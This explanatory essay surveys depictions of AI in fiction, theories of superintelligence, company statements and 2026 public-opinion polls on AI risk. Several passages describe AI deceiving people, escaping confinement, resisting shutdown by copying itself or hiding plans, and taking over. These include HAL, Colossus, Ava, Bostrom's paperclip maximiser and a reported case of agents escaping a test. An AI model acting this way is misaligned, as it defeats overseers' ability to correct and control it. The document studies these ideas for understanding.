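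HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), speaks calmly, takes pride in its record and apparently fears death. It reports a fault that nobody else can find. HAL reads the lips of two astronauts as they discuss disconnecting it, then kills all but one of the crew. The film leaves the reason for HAL's error unclear. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, HAL errs because secret orders forced it to deceive its crew, although it was built to report accurately.

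In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the US government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that no enemy can switch it off, which also keeps its designer out. Colossus links up with its Soviet counterpart, and when the two governments cut the connection, the computers fire missiles to make them restore it. Colossus is ambitious but not resentful, and it promises to end war and famine if everyone obeys it.

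*The Terminator* (1984) has two kinds of machine. Skynet, a military computer network, decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war that destroys civilisation. Its weapon is a killer robot, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, that looks human and has a mission but no feelings. The robot became the famous image rather than Skynet, which the audience never sees.

In *Ex Machina* (2014), a technology billionaire asks a young programmer, Caleb, to judge whether the robot Ava is conscious. Turing's test hid the players from the judge, but Caleb can see Ava, whom the billionaire designed to attract him. Ava is a prisoner and uses the test to escape. She wins Caleb's affection and gets him to open the doors, a plan that would work whether or not she felt anything for him. She then kills her maker with another robot's help and leaves Caleb locked inside.

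### Four hopes and four fears

Cave and Dihal looked for patterns across 300 fictional and non-fictional works. Their paper, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), pairs each of four hopes with a fear and treats control as the factor that links them.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI lets people live much longer | Inhumanity: they lose their identity and become more machine than human |
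| Ease: AI frees people from work | Obsolescence: nobody needs them any more |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people prefer machines to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: that power turns against them |

*R.U.R.* fits two of the pairs. The company's manager promises that robots will make goods almost free and abolish work, but people are left with nothing to do and stop having children. Governments also buy robots as soldiers, which arms the future rebels. The scheme shows that humanity is already dying out when the robots attack, which a summary of the revolt would miss. But it has no category for the robots' own fear, which arises because they cannot reproduce and the instructions for making them have been burnt.

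*Her* (2013) fits less neatly. Theodore, a lonely man who writes other people's personal letters for a living, falls in love with Samantha, an operating system with a voice and no body. She is curious and affectionate, and seems to have feelings of her own. The romance offers him gratification, but it also suggests alienation, as his former wife accuses him of avoiding the difficulties of a real relationship. He is hurt most when Samantha admits that she is talking to 8,316 others at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. Later all the operating systems leave, and Theodore turns to a human friend. Samantha has outgrown him without rebelling, so the ending is closer to obsolescence, though in love rather than work.

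Whether an idea counts as a hope or a fear depends on who is asked. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal presented the eight ideas to the British public, and more respondents were concerned than excited about gratification and dominance, two of the supposed hopes. They also say the scheme describes Anglophone Western stories, so it may not fit others.

### Is Japan at ease with robots?

A common claim is that people in the West fear robots, while people in Japan see them as friends. Oxford Political Review's *Robot Dialectics* (2019) makes a strong version of this claim, saying that robots in Japanese media are companions rather than enemies. The best-known characters support this. Astro Boy, the hero of a comic that began in 1952, is a friendly robot child. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report based on workshops with more than 150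 experts, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. It finds that Japanese fiction shows intelligent machines less often as servants and more often as friends or tools.

The evidence suggests that Japan's most popular works put more emphasis on friendly robots, but the fear of thinking machines exists there too. Astro Boy's maker builds him to replace a dead son and then rejects him, according to the science fiction magazine Reactor. Astro Boy's creator, Osamu Tezuka, had already drawn a robot revolt in his comic *Metropolis* (1949). Tetsujin 28, a giant robot from a 1956 comic, has no will of its own and obeys whoever holds the remote control, so it is as dangerous as its operator. In the film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), an AI breaks into people's minds and demands political asylum. A Japanese roboticist, Masahiro Mori, also described the unease that almost-human robots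 can cause.

Some of the contrast may come from Western pictures of Asia. *AI Imaginaries in Asia* (2025) discusses "techno-Orientalism", the habit of using Asia as a futuristic, alien backdrop. It argues that films such as *Blade Runner* (1982) reflected and shaped American ideas about Japan. A reader who knows Japan mainly through such films could easily mistake a stereotype for a national attitude.

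In the *Liezi*, an old Daoist text from China, an artificer named Yan Shi shows King Mu a figure that sings and dances. When it winks at the king's concubines, the king is furious and ready to execute Yan Shi. Yan Shi takes the figure apart to prove that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint, and the king's anger turns to admiration. Like Ava, the figure has a body and appears to feel desire, but this story ends in praise for the craftsman.

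Cave and Dihal's edited collection *Imagining AI* (Oxford University Press, 2023) brings together research on how cultures around the world picture intelligent machines. It starts from the view that Hollywood dominates perceptions in the English-speaking West and beyond, while other visions vary with religion, philosophy, literature and film. *Toward a pluralism of perspectives on AI* (Ho and Hoang, 2024) reviews the book's 25 chapters. Such research can show that a tradition contains a certain picture, but surveys are needed to measure how many people in a country share it.

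### The race and gender of imagined machines

Most of the machines in the American and British films above look or sound white. Cave and Dihal (2020), in *The Whiteness of AI*, argue that the same is true of robots, voice assistants, stock images and films in general. They searched Google Images for "artificial intelligence" and found mostly abstract pictures, though the few human hands and humanoid robots were white. Adding "robot" to the search produced mostly white humanoids.

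Cave and Dihal give three explanations for why thinking machines are pictured as white. White designers may copy themselves without noticing. Western culture has long associated intelligence, professional work and power with white people, so it pictures a powerful machine as white. White robot servants also allow a fantasy of leisure with no people of colour in it, even as servants. Cave and Dihal consider the first explanation insufficient because white authors have often made aliens non-white, such as Ming the Merciless in *Flash Gordon*. But an invading alien is a foreigner by definition, while a robot usually comes from the hero's own society, so designers copying themselves could still explain much of the pattern.

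Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021), a hostile opinion piece, objects that the paper shows only 39 images, several of them of the same robot. It also argues that white plastic suggests race no more than a white bathtub does, and lists omissions such as Kyoko, the Japanese-looking robot in *Ex Machina*. The small sample is a fair criticism of any claim about how common the pattern is. On the plastic, Cave and Dihal cite an experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, who coloured pictures of a robot to match the skin of white and Black people. Between 53 and 70 per cent of participants assigned it the matching race, and only 7 to 20 per cent answered that race did not apply. So people do see race in robots, but because the experiment used skin tones, it doesn't show whether they see race in plain white plastic.

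AI Myths' *AI equals shiny humanoid robots* reports a larger count by the researcher Beth Singler, who collected 79 pictures of a human hand reaching towards a robot's. The human hand was white in all 79 and male in 78. This is good evidence of who represents humanity in such pictures, but not of the machine's race. The pictures also imitate Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*, which explains part of the result.

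Machines often have a gender too. Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, points out that 14 of the 18 robots in Cave and Dihal's second search look male and deep in thought, while companies mostly sell assistants with female names and soothing voices. She finds that female AIs in films tend to be seducers or love interests and male ones fighters. The Royal Society's report makes a similar point about *Ex Machina*, in which the man who judges Ava's intelligence was chosen because he would find her attractive. *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata* rereads the four hopes and fears in terms of gender.

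Park also doubts that whiteness always signals superiority. She reads the Terminator as a "dark" outsider who threatens a white family. She also argues that casting more actors of colour would not remove stereotypes, since Kyoko is a silent servant. Cave and Dihal (2021), in *Race and AI*, reply that white characters can be any kind of person, while audiences take a character of colour to represent a whole group. A film can therefore have a varied cast and still give its non-white machines only stereotyped roles. These are interpretations, and counting characters by race could not settle them.

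### What the stories leave out

Much real AI has no face, and the Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) gives the example of systems that help doctors detect breast cancer. Films, however, need actors and conflict. The 2018 report adds that perfect worlds make dull stories and that studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. British newspapers, short of time and money, often illustrate articles about AI safety with pictures of the Terminator.

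This format is poorly suited to showing slow change in institutions. If a benefits office lets software make a few more decisions each year, there is no single day when the machine takes over. Software can also do harm without malice, as when a program trained on biased records treats people unfairly. Most of the famous films also focus on one machine with one plan, but real trouble could come from many systems reacting to each other. For example, two shops' pricing programs can keep raising prices in response to each other, though neither owner intended it.

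Asimov's circling robot means no harm, and Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels imagine a society run by many benevolent AIs. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms and depend on a vast machine that nobody fully understands any more. It begins to fail in small ways. The music jars and the air turns foul, and people complain to a committee but eventually get used to the faults. By the time they learn that the machine's repair system is also broken, nobody knows how to fix it.

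## How do researchers and companies picture a superintelligence?

Machines in fiction mostly have motives that audiences recognise, such as resentment, ambition or fear of death. Researchers disagree about whether a real superintelligence would have any of these. Some expect a mind so alien that human psychology would not help us understand it. Others expect a collection of tools, an ordinary technology, or a system whose character comes from human writing. Several researchers accuse their opponents of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human feelings, motives or character to something that is not human.

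### The intelligence explosion

Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still better one, and so on. He had described the route to such a machine three years earlier. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but that only about a million of those years were spent in human form. He concluded that the main difficulty was to reach the level of a small lizard. His steps were:

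1. Build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard.
2. Spend many times as much to build one with that of a human baby.
3. Add a small percentage to the cost and reach the level of a baby Isaac Newton, or better.
4. Educate this machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

Good expected science to advance faster than ever from that point, which he guessed would come in 1978. He saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have an upper limit, but doubted it.

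The fourth step has to repeat, and whether it speeds up depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose each machine designs a successor that works twice as fast, and the first design takes a year. If every design takes the same amount of work, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and the endless series fits into two years. If each design takes twice as much work as the last, every generation takes a year. If each takes three times as much, progress slows down even though machines do all the work, with generations taking 12 months, 18 months, 27 months and so on.

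Genewein and colleagues consider the fundamental difficulty in forecasting AI to be judging whether research will speed up faster than the problems get harder. They estimate that "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Hardware multiplies it by 1.5, spending by 2.5 and algorithms by 3. If AI sped up AI research enough, the growth rate could rise. They expect this growth to level off eventually, as it does in other finite systems, but nobody knows at what point.

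In his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom suggested that the explosion from human level to superintelligence could take days rather than years, because reaching human level looked much harder than going beyond it. Today's systems complicate this picture because their abilities are uneven. A model can help to settle a famous problem in mathematics while research agents still produce papers that experts reject, so there is no single moment at which AI passes from low ability to genius.

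### Any goal at any level of intelligence

The explosion argument is about how a superintelligence might arise, not what it would do. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. By 1965 Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought man would probably build it "in his own image".

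Bostrom (2012) doubts that a superintelligence would resemble its makers. In *The Superintelligent Will*, he defends the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on an island.

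One objection is that an intelligent being would realise that counting sand is pointless, or that harming people is wrong. Bostrom replies that even if moral truths exist, and motivate everyone who fully understands them, a system could plan superbly and still lack whatever it takes to understand them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit calls the man irrational, but the man could still be excellent at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays. The reply depends on Bostrom's narrow definition of "intelligence". Someone who counts wisdom as part of intelligence can reject the thesis as worded, but a system that planned superbly in order to count sand would be just as dangerous whether or not we called it intelligent.

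The thesis is about what is possible, not what developers are likely to build. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues for a similar but narrower claim, that superintelligent agents can exist with essentially any goal. Bostrom goes further and says that a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. This made sense if programmers were going to write the goal themselves. But today's language models are first trained on human writing, and nobody knows how to give one a single exact goal of any kind, so this part of his argument is less convincing now.

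Bostrom's second thesis, "instrumental convergence", is that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. He discusses five:

- continuing to exist;
- keeping its present final goals;
- becoming better at reasoning;
- improving its technology;
- acquiring resources.

He doesn't think of these as urges. He notes that most people file a tax return because it keeps them out of trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

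The second item on the list can help people or harm them, because it would give a system with a mistaken goal a reason to resist correction and a system that cared about people a reason to go on caring. In 2003 Bostrom concluded that the safest course was probably to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", since it could help prevent other disasters.

### The paperclip example

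Bostrom's best-known illustration, also from the 2003 paper, is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. To use invented numbers, suppose the system expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps running and none if its owners switch it off, and it puts the chance of a switch-off at 10 per cent. That risk lowers its expected output by 100 million paperclips, so any way of removing the risk that lowers output by less than that would serve its goal. It might copy itself to other computers, hide its plans, or persuade its owners not to switch it off.

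More metal and energy would also mean more paperclips. In Bostrom's version, the system turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. People could interfere with this, and their bodies contain matter the system could use.

A superintelligence could harm people in pursuit of a goal such as making paperclips without hating them or being conscious. A chess program can sacrifice a pawn without feeling anything, and I. J. Good had already remarked that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to calculate digits of pi.

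Asking for fewer paperclips may not help. Bostrom imagines a system with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips. It makes them but can't be completely certain that it counted correctly. Each check makes success slightly more probable, so it counts again and then gathers resources for more checks. If checking has no downside and the system has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. The argument doesn't apply to a system that stops when a result is good enough, or one that also aims to use few resources, though developers may not be able to build such a system reliably.

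The example also assumes a single system that has a fixed goal, plans far ahead and has no serious rivals. Bostrom accepts that powerful competitors would complicate matters in ways nobody fully understands. A paperclip maker that depended on people, or was threatened by other machines, might cooperate for as long as that produced more paperclips. Its owner would struggle to tell whether it valued people or was cooperating only until it could make more paperclips some other way.

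### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador think the fear of a machine takeover rests on a mistake about biology. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate history, when clever animals could rise in the group and leave more offspring. They say intelligence does not itself create that drive. Their counterexamples are female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans, which live mostly alone. They add that AI never went through natural selection, so it had no need to develop a survival instinct.

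Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that dystopias about AI project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

These are good arguments against HAL and Skynet as portraits of real AI. They are weaker against Bostrom, who agrees that intelligence supplies the means and not the goal. His paperclip maker has no wish to dominate anyone, but it could still harm people in pursuit of its goal, just as a government building a motorway forces homeowners to move without wanting power over them. LeCun and Zador conclude that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it", which assumes that people will manage to set the goals they intend. Bostrom worries that they won't. LeCun and Zador consider war, unemployment and failures in critical systems much more pressing dangers, none of which requires AI to rebel.

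Something like natural selection could still affect AI. Three biologists and AI scholars warned of "evolvable AI" in a scientific journal, and Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that it wants "nothing much". Developers already copy some models and retire others. If customers choose which models are kept, selection should favour those that are helpful, or at least seem so. If models could copy themselves without permission, selection would favour those that spread best, whatever their makers wanted. LeCun and Zador's argument is therefore much stronger while people control the copying.

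### One mind or many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a superintelligence need not be an agent with a goal of its own. Developers build AI to perform tasks such as translation, and he expects them to continue until AI services cover practically every task, including the development of new services. A company that wants a bridge could have one system propose designs, another estimate the costs and a third look for faults, while engineers make the decision. The full collection of services could outperform any group of experts, though no service would have a goal beyond its own task.

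Drexler expects AI to speed up AI research, so he accepts a kind of intelligence explosion. But he expects the improvement to happen across a whole research organisation, without any single machine having to rewrite itself. He argues that by the time somebody could build a dangerous self-improving agent, the world would probably already have superintelligent services to help deal with it. He does not call this outcome safe, since criminals could use the services too and some of the products could be addictive.

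Since 2019, companies have built large general models that each do thousands of tasks, and they also sell AI agents. If Drexler's picture means a separate system for every job, it looks less natural now than it did then. His main point still holds, because one general model can do many limited jobs without having an overall plan.

It may also be hard to say whether a superintelligence is one system or many. Genewein and colleagues point out that people can copy a digital system together with its memories, and that the copies can share what they learn. They imagine a superintelligence made of vast numbers of nearly identical copies that cooperate closely, which would behave much like a single mind. They also imagine a market of very different specialists, which is closer to Drexler's services.

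Good wrote in 1962 that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. He imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit and deciding to join together. He presented this as a possible route to world government and wanted the United Nations in charge. Eight years later, the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* portrayed much the same idea as a nightmare.

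### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject both the hopeful and the frightening pictures of superintelligence because both treat AI as something like "a separate species". They call electricity and the internet normal too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict the foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat AI.

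*AI as Normal Technology* separates three stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Diffusion is the slow process in which people and organisations adopt these products and change how they work. In slides with the same title, Narayanan points to a big gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. Even if a diagnostic model passes an exam, a hospital needs patient records in a usable form, trained staff, and rules about who is responsible for mistakes before it can use the model. According to a course summary by Aalborg University, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, with existing institutions able to keep people in control.

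They also reject the idea of a "fast takeoff", a sudden jump to superintelligence, so they see little point in planning for what would follow. In a passage that the law review site Jotwell quotes, they compare this with the first Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity.

*AI is not normal technology*, a critic's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that gradual effects don't make a technology normal, because the effects may be gradual only at first. This is a fair objection to their prediction. An AI company can also use its own models for research without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt them, so slow adoption elsewhere would not necessarily delay an intelligence explosion. Slow adoption could still limit what the resulting system can do outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument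 is strongest as an explanation of why a remarkable model can exist for years before most workplaces change much.

### Characters from human writing

Language models talk like people, a feature that both Bostrom's alien mind and the "normal" technology leave out. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a vast amount of human writing. To continue a confession or an angry letter convincingly, the model has to learn a lot about the kind of person who would write it. Further training then steers the model towards one fairly stable character, usually a helpful assistant. Some researchers therefore expect advanced AI to have human-like characters, with motives people could understand roughly as they understand those of a person in a novel.

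One of Bostrom's ways to predict a superintelligence's motives is inheritance, where a digital copy of a human brain keeps the motives of the original. A language model is a much looser copy because it is based on many people's words instead of one person's brain, but it is closer to inheritance than a machine whose goal is to count sand. Genewein and colleagues find that training on human data seems to produce models that can reason with human concepts, though they leave open whether this goes deep enough.

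The main doubt is whether the assistant's character controls what the system does, especially in situations unlike any in its training. Bostrom warned that inherited goals could become corrupted as a mind grows more capable. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks, for example, may teach it habits that don't fit the assistant's character. A human-like character might not be safe either, since human writing is full of liars and tyrants and includes hostile machines like those in the Terminator films.

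A system can be human-like in some respects and alien in others. Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* reported that Wang credited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to an "alien mind" that humans don't understand. The model behind that proof can also chat pleasantly about it.

### What the companies promise

AI companies usually present superintelligence as a servant of its users. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence", an AI that would help each person pursue their own goals. That November, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced "humanist superintelligence", which is supposed to serve people within set limits instead of acting with full autonomy. Neither description explains how the company would ensure that a system far more capable than its users keeps serving them.

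Mint's *OpenAI warns of catastrophic risk amid exponential AI development* reports that OpenAI described AI as a future "foundational utility", comparable to electricity or clean water, and expected it to make "very small discoveries" in 2026. The Riemann proof went well beyond that forecast. In the same month as the forecast, OpenAI also wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems "without being able to robustly align and control them", according to *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025). Aligning a system means making its goals and behaviour match what people intend.

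Anthropic treats an intelligence explosion as a real possibility. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the company, writes in *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* that people may soon be able to build an AI smart enough to develop its own successor. Clark calls it "hubris or insanity" to think the technology carries no risk, but also considers the technology one of the best ways for humanity to advance.

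Alexandr Wang's post of 22 November 2026 was much more pessimistic than Meta's promise of the year before. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unlimited self-improvement, or of a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans in every field. There is no accepted scale for such a comparison, but his worry doesn't depend on the exact number. Wang opposed any "handover" of society to AI and criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable. The next day he added that Zuckerberg wanted all AI companies to devote most of their computing power to customers instead of self-improvement, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

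Wang expects AI to automate AI research on the grounds that such work is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis. The inference is shaky, because AI researchers also have to choose worthwhile questions and wait for expensive experiments. Common Dreams reported that the statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should make it do so. Companies also have a commercial interest in describing their products as immensely powerful, whether as a promise or as a warning, so their statements are better evidence of what they plan to build than of what will happen.

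### What would count as evidence

These pictures differ on three questions, and each has observations that would favour one answer over the other.

| Question | Evidence for the first answer | Evidence for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| One system or many? | One developer's system pulls so far ahead that no rival can check it | Rival systems stay close, and most AI work consists of separate, limited jobs |
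| Sudden or gradual? | AI does most AI research, and each gain comes sooner than the last | AI does most AI research, but the pace of progress stays level or falls |
| Alien or human-like motives? | Systems pursue a goal in ways that no human character would explain | Systems behave in character even in situations unlike their training |

Wang says that AI still lacks know-how in particular fields, "plumbing and experimentation", rather than intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal technology", could accept much of that list, since these things slow AI's spread. But Wang expects the obstacles to fall quickly, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last for decades, so the spread of AI through ordinary workplaces is a better test of their views than another mathematical proof. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Chollet as saying that AI could not yet do any 2022 job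 from start to finish. If AI did all the work of several occupations without human supervision within a few years, that would be strong evidence against the slow view.

A single product launch shouldn't change people's views of AI much in either direction. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay rose after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, but in their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call this strange and ask how reliable people's evidence was if one update could change their minds.

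Motives are the hardest of the three to test. Suppose a language model resists being switched off. Bostrom's theory predicts this if staying on would help the model reach its goal. The theory of human-like characters also predicts it, because the model was trained on many stories in which computers plead for their lives. An experimenter could try to separate the two explanations by varying the task and the character independently. Bostrom's theory would gain support if the model resists only when shutdown would prevent it from finishing the task, whatever character it has been given. The theory of human-like characters would gain support if the model also resists after the task is done, and mainly when it plays a character who fears death.

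## How many people are afraid, and of what?

Many people are afraid of AI, though most have no settled theory of how a superintelligence would behave. In the United States, about two-thirds of adults think AI is developing too fast, and about a third see a serious risk that it will destroy humanity. A larger share fear for jobs, computer security and people's ability to think for themselves. Fear seems weaker in several developing countries, though the evidence there is more limited.

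Pollsters ask about different aspects of the fear of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers concern about human survival. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked people to rate a list of dangers, as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the speed of development, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) separates harm by AI itself from harm by people who use it, while Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether people feel more concerned or more excited. Chapman University's yearly survey, covered in Tangermann's *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting* (2026), ranks AI among many other fears. The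 largest sample comes from a YouGov survey for Anthropic, summarised in The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*.

The table gives their questions in shortened form.

| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |
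| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 US adults | How high is the risk of each of these consequences of AI's growth? | "High risk" of hacking 73%, of job losses 65%, of human extinction 33% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Do you worry that AI will act on its own to harm people? That people will use it to harm others? | Most worry about each, and more about human use |
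| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally |
| Chapman University | Published October 2026 | US adults | How afraid are you of each item on a long list? | AI in politics ranks third, AI in the economy seventh |
| Anthropic/YouGov | November–December 2025 | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Which of these worries about AI do you share? | Job loss 64%, a rogue AI destroying civilisation 27% |

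Polls agree closely on how many people think AI is advancing too quickly: 64 per cent in the AP-NORC poll, 63 per cent in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February, and 65 per cent in YouGov (2026), from around the end of May. Pew's figure was barely lower than the others even though it let people answer "not sure", which 16 per cent did.

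Opinions of AI as a whole vary much more, because they depend on which answers a poll offers. In the ABC poll nearly everyone chose a side, with 57 per cent calling AI bad for society and 42 per cent calling it good. In March YouGov (2026) also let people answer that the effects would be equally positive and negative, and 47 per cent expected mostly or entirely negative effects while 16 per cent expected positive ones. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent saw a negative impact and 11 per cent a positive one. The other half were unsure or did not answer. The negative share was about a third smaller in the last of these polls than in the first, and the positive share about three-quarters smaller. Many people who call AI good when they have to choose evidently do not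 hold that view very firmly.

### What people fear most

Two of the surveys above asked about several dangers at once. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited by* describes a third, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults in August 2025. The three surveys listed different dangers, so many cells in the table are empty.

| Fear | ABC/Post/Ipsos: "high risk" | Anthropic/YouGov: a worry | Reuters/Ipsos: concerned |
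|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | | |
| Misinformation or political chaos | | 52% | 77% |
| Lost jobs | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| Consequences beyond human control | | | 67% |
| People unable to think or decide for themselves | 62% | 56% | |
| AI's use of electricity | | | 61% |
| More economic inequality | 54% | | |
| Human extinction, or the end of civilisation | 33% | 27% | |

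Job loss comes first or second in all three surveys. Hacking tops the ABC list, in a survey taken a few months after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. Extinction comes last in both surveys that include it, but it may not be what people care about least. ABC asked how high each risk is, and someone can think extinction is unlikely and still consider it the worst item on the list.

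It is harder to tell how much people fear losing control of AI. The 67 per cent who expected "consequences beyond our control" may have been thinking of anything from a flood of fake videos to a machine that nobody can switch off. About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that it is highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but they could think so without expecting to lose that control. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so, the same order that CBS found.

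In the Anthropic survey, about one in five of those who worry about dependence on AI would struggle if it disappeared tomorrow, compared with roughly a third of those who don't worry. That means about a quarter of Americans would struggle, and more than half of them are not worried. The people who worry seem to be thinking mostly of others. Teachers and people in arts and design worry most, at 61 per cent, and construction workers least, at 39 per cent. In 2025 Pew Research Center found that 53 per cent of adults expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, while 16 per cent expected AI to improve it.

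People generally see more danger from AI for society than for themselves. In March 2026, 70 per cent told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 per cent feared for their own, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). These answers are consistent, because if a tenth of jobs disappeared, most workers would still keep theirs. In June, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reported that about half feared someone in their household could lose work. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,519 adults to rate AI's risks on a five-point scale. One of the top two points was chosen by 49 per cent for the risk to society, 35 per cent for the risk to the average American, and 24 per cent for the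 risk to themselves.

All these answers came in response to a list or a question about AI. Salience, how much an issue matters to people unprompted, is much lower. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from early summer. Of these, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, and 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. One voter in four thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. "Don't care" is a harsh reading, because voters may choose issues that they expect politicians to act on or that affect them this year. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, and said he had no way to control what happens.

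The Chapman survey ranks fears by how many people report them, not by how strong they are. Tangermann takes AI's higher rank to mean that Americans are more scared of AI than of a loved one's terminal illness, but someone who ticks "AI in politics" may still fear a parent's cancer far more. The two AI items are about politics and the economy rather than rebellious machines. Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a Chapman sociologist, warned that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story".

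### 73 per cent or 33 per cent?

Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. Two weeks later, 33 per cent told ABC's pollsters that there was a high risk of extinction. The difference does not show that the fear had halved, because people can be concerned about a threat without thinking the risk is high.

The same belief can produce poll answers that seem to conflict. Someone who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 5 per cent could reasonably tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, because one in twenty is a terrible chance of losing everyone. She could also tell ABC that the risk is not high, and another pollster that extinction is unlikely.

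Results from other polls fall between the two figures. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey of 2,064 adults in September that let people rate the risk. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025) covers a Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in October 2025. The oldest entry below is from Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
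| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | About 75% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned about human survival | 73% |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very concerned about human survival | 38% |
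| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | At least a significant risk | 37% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of extinction | 33% |
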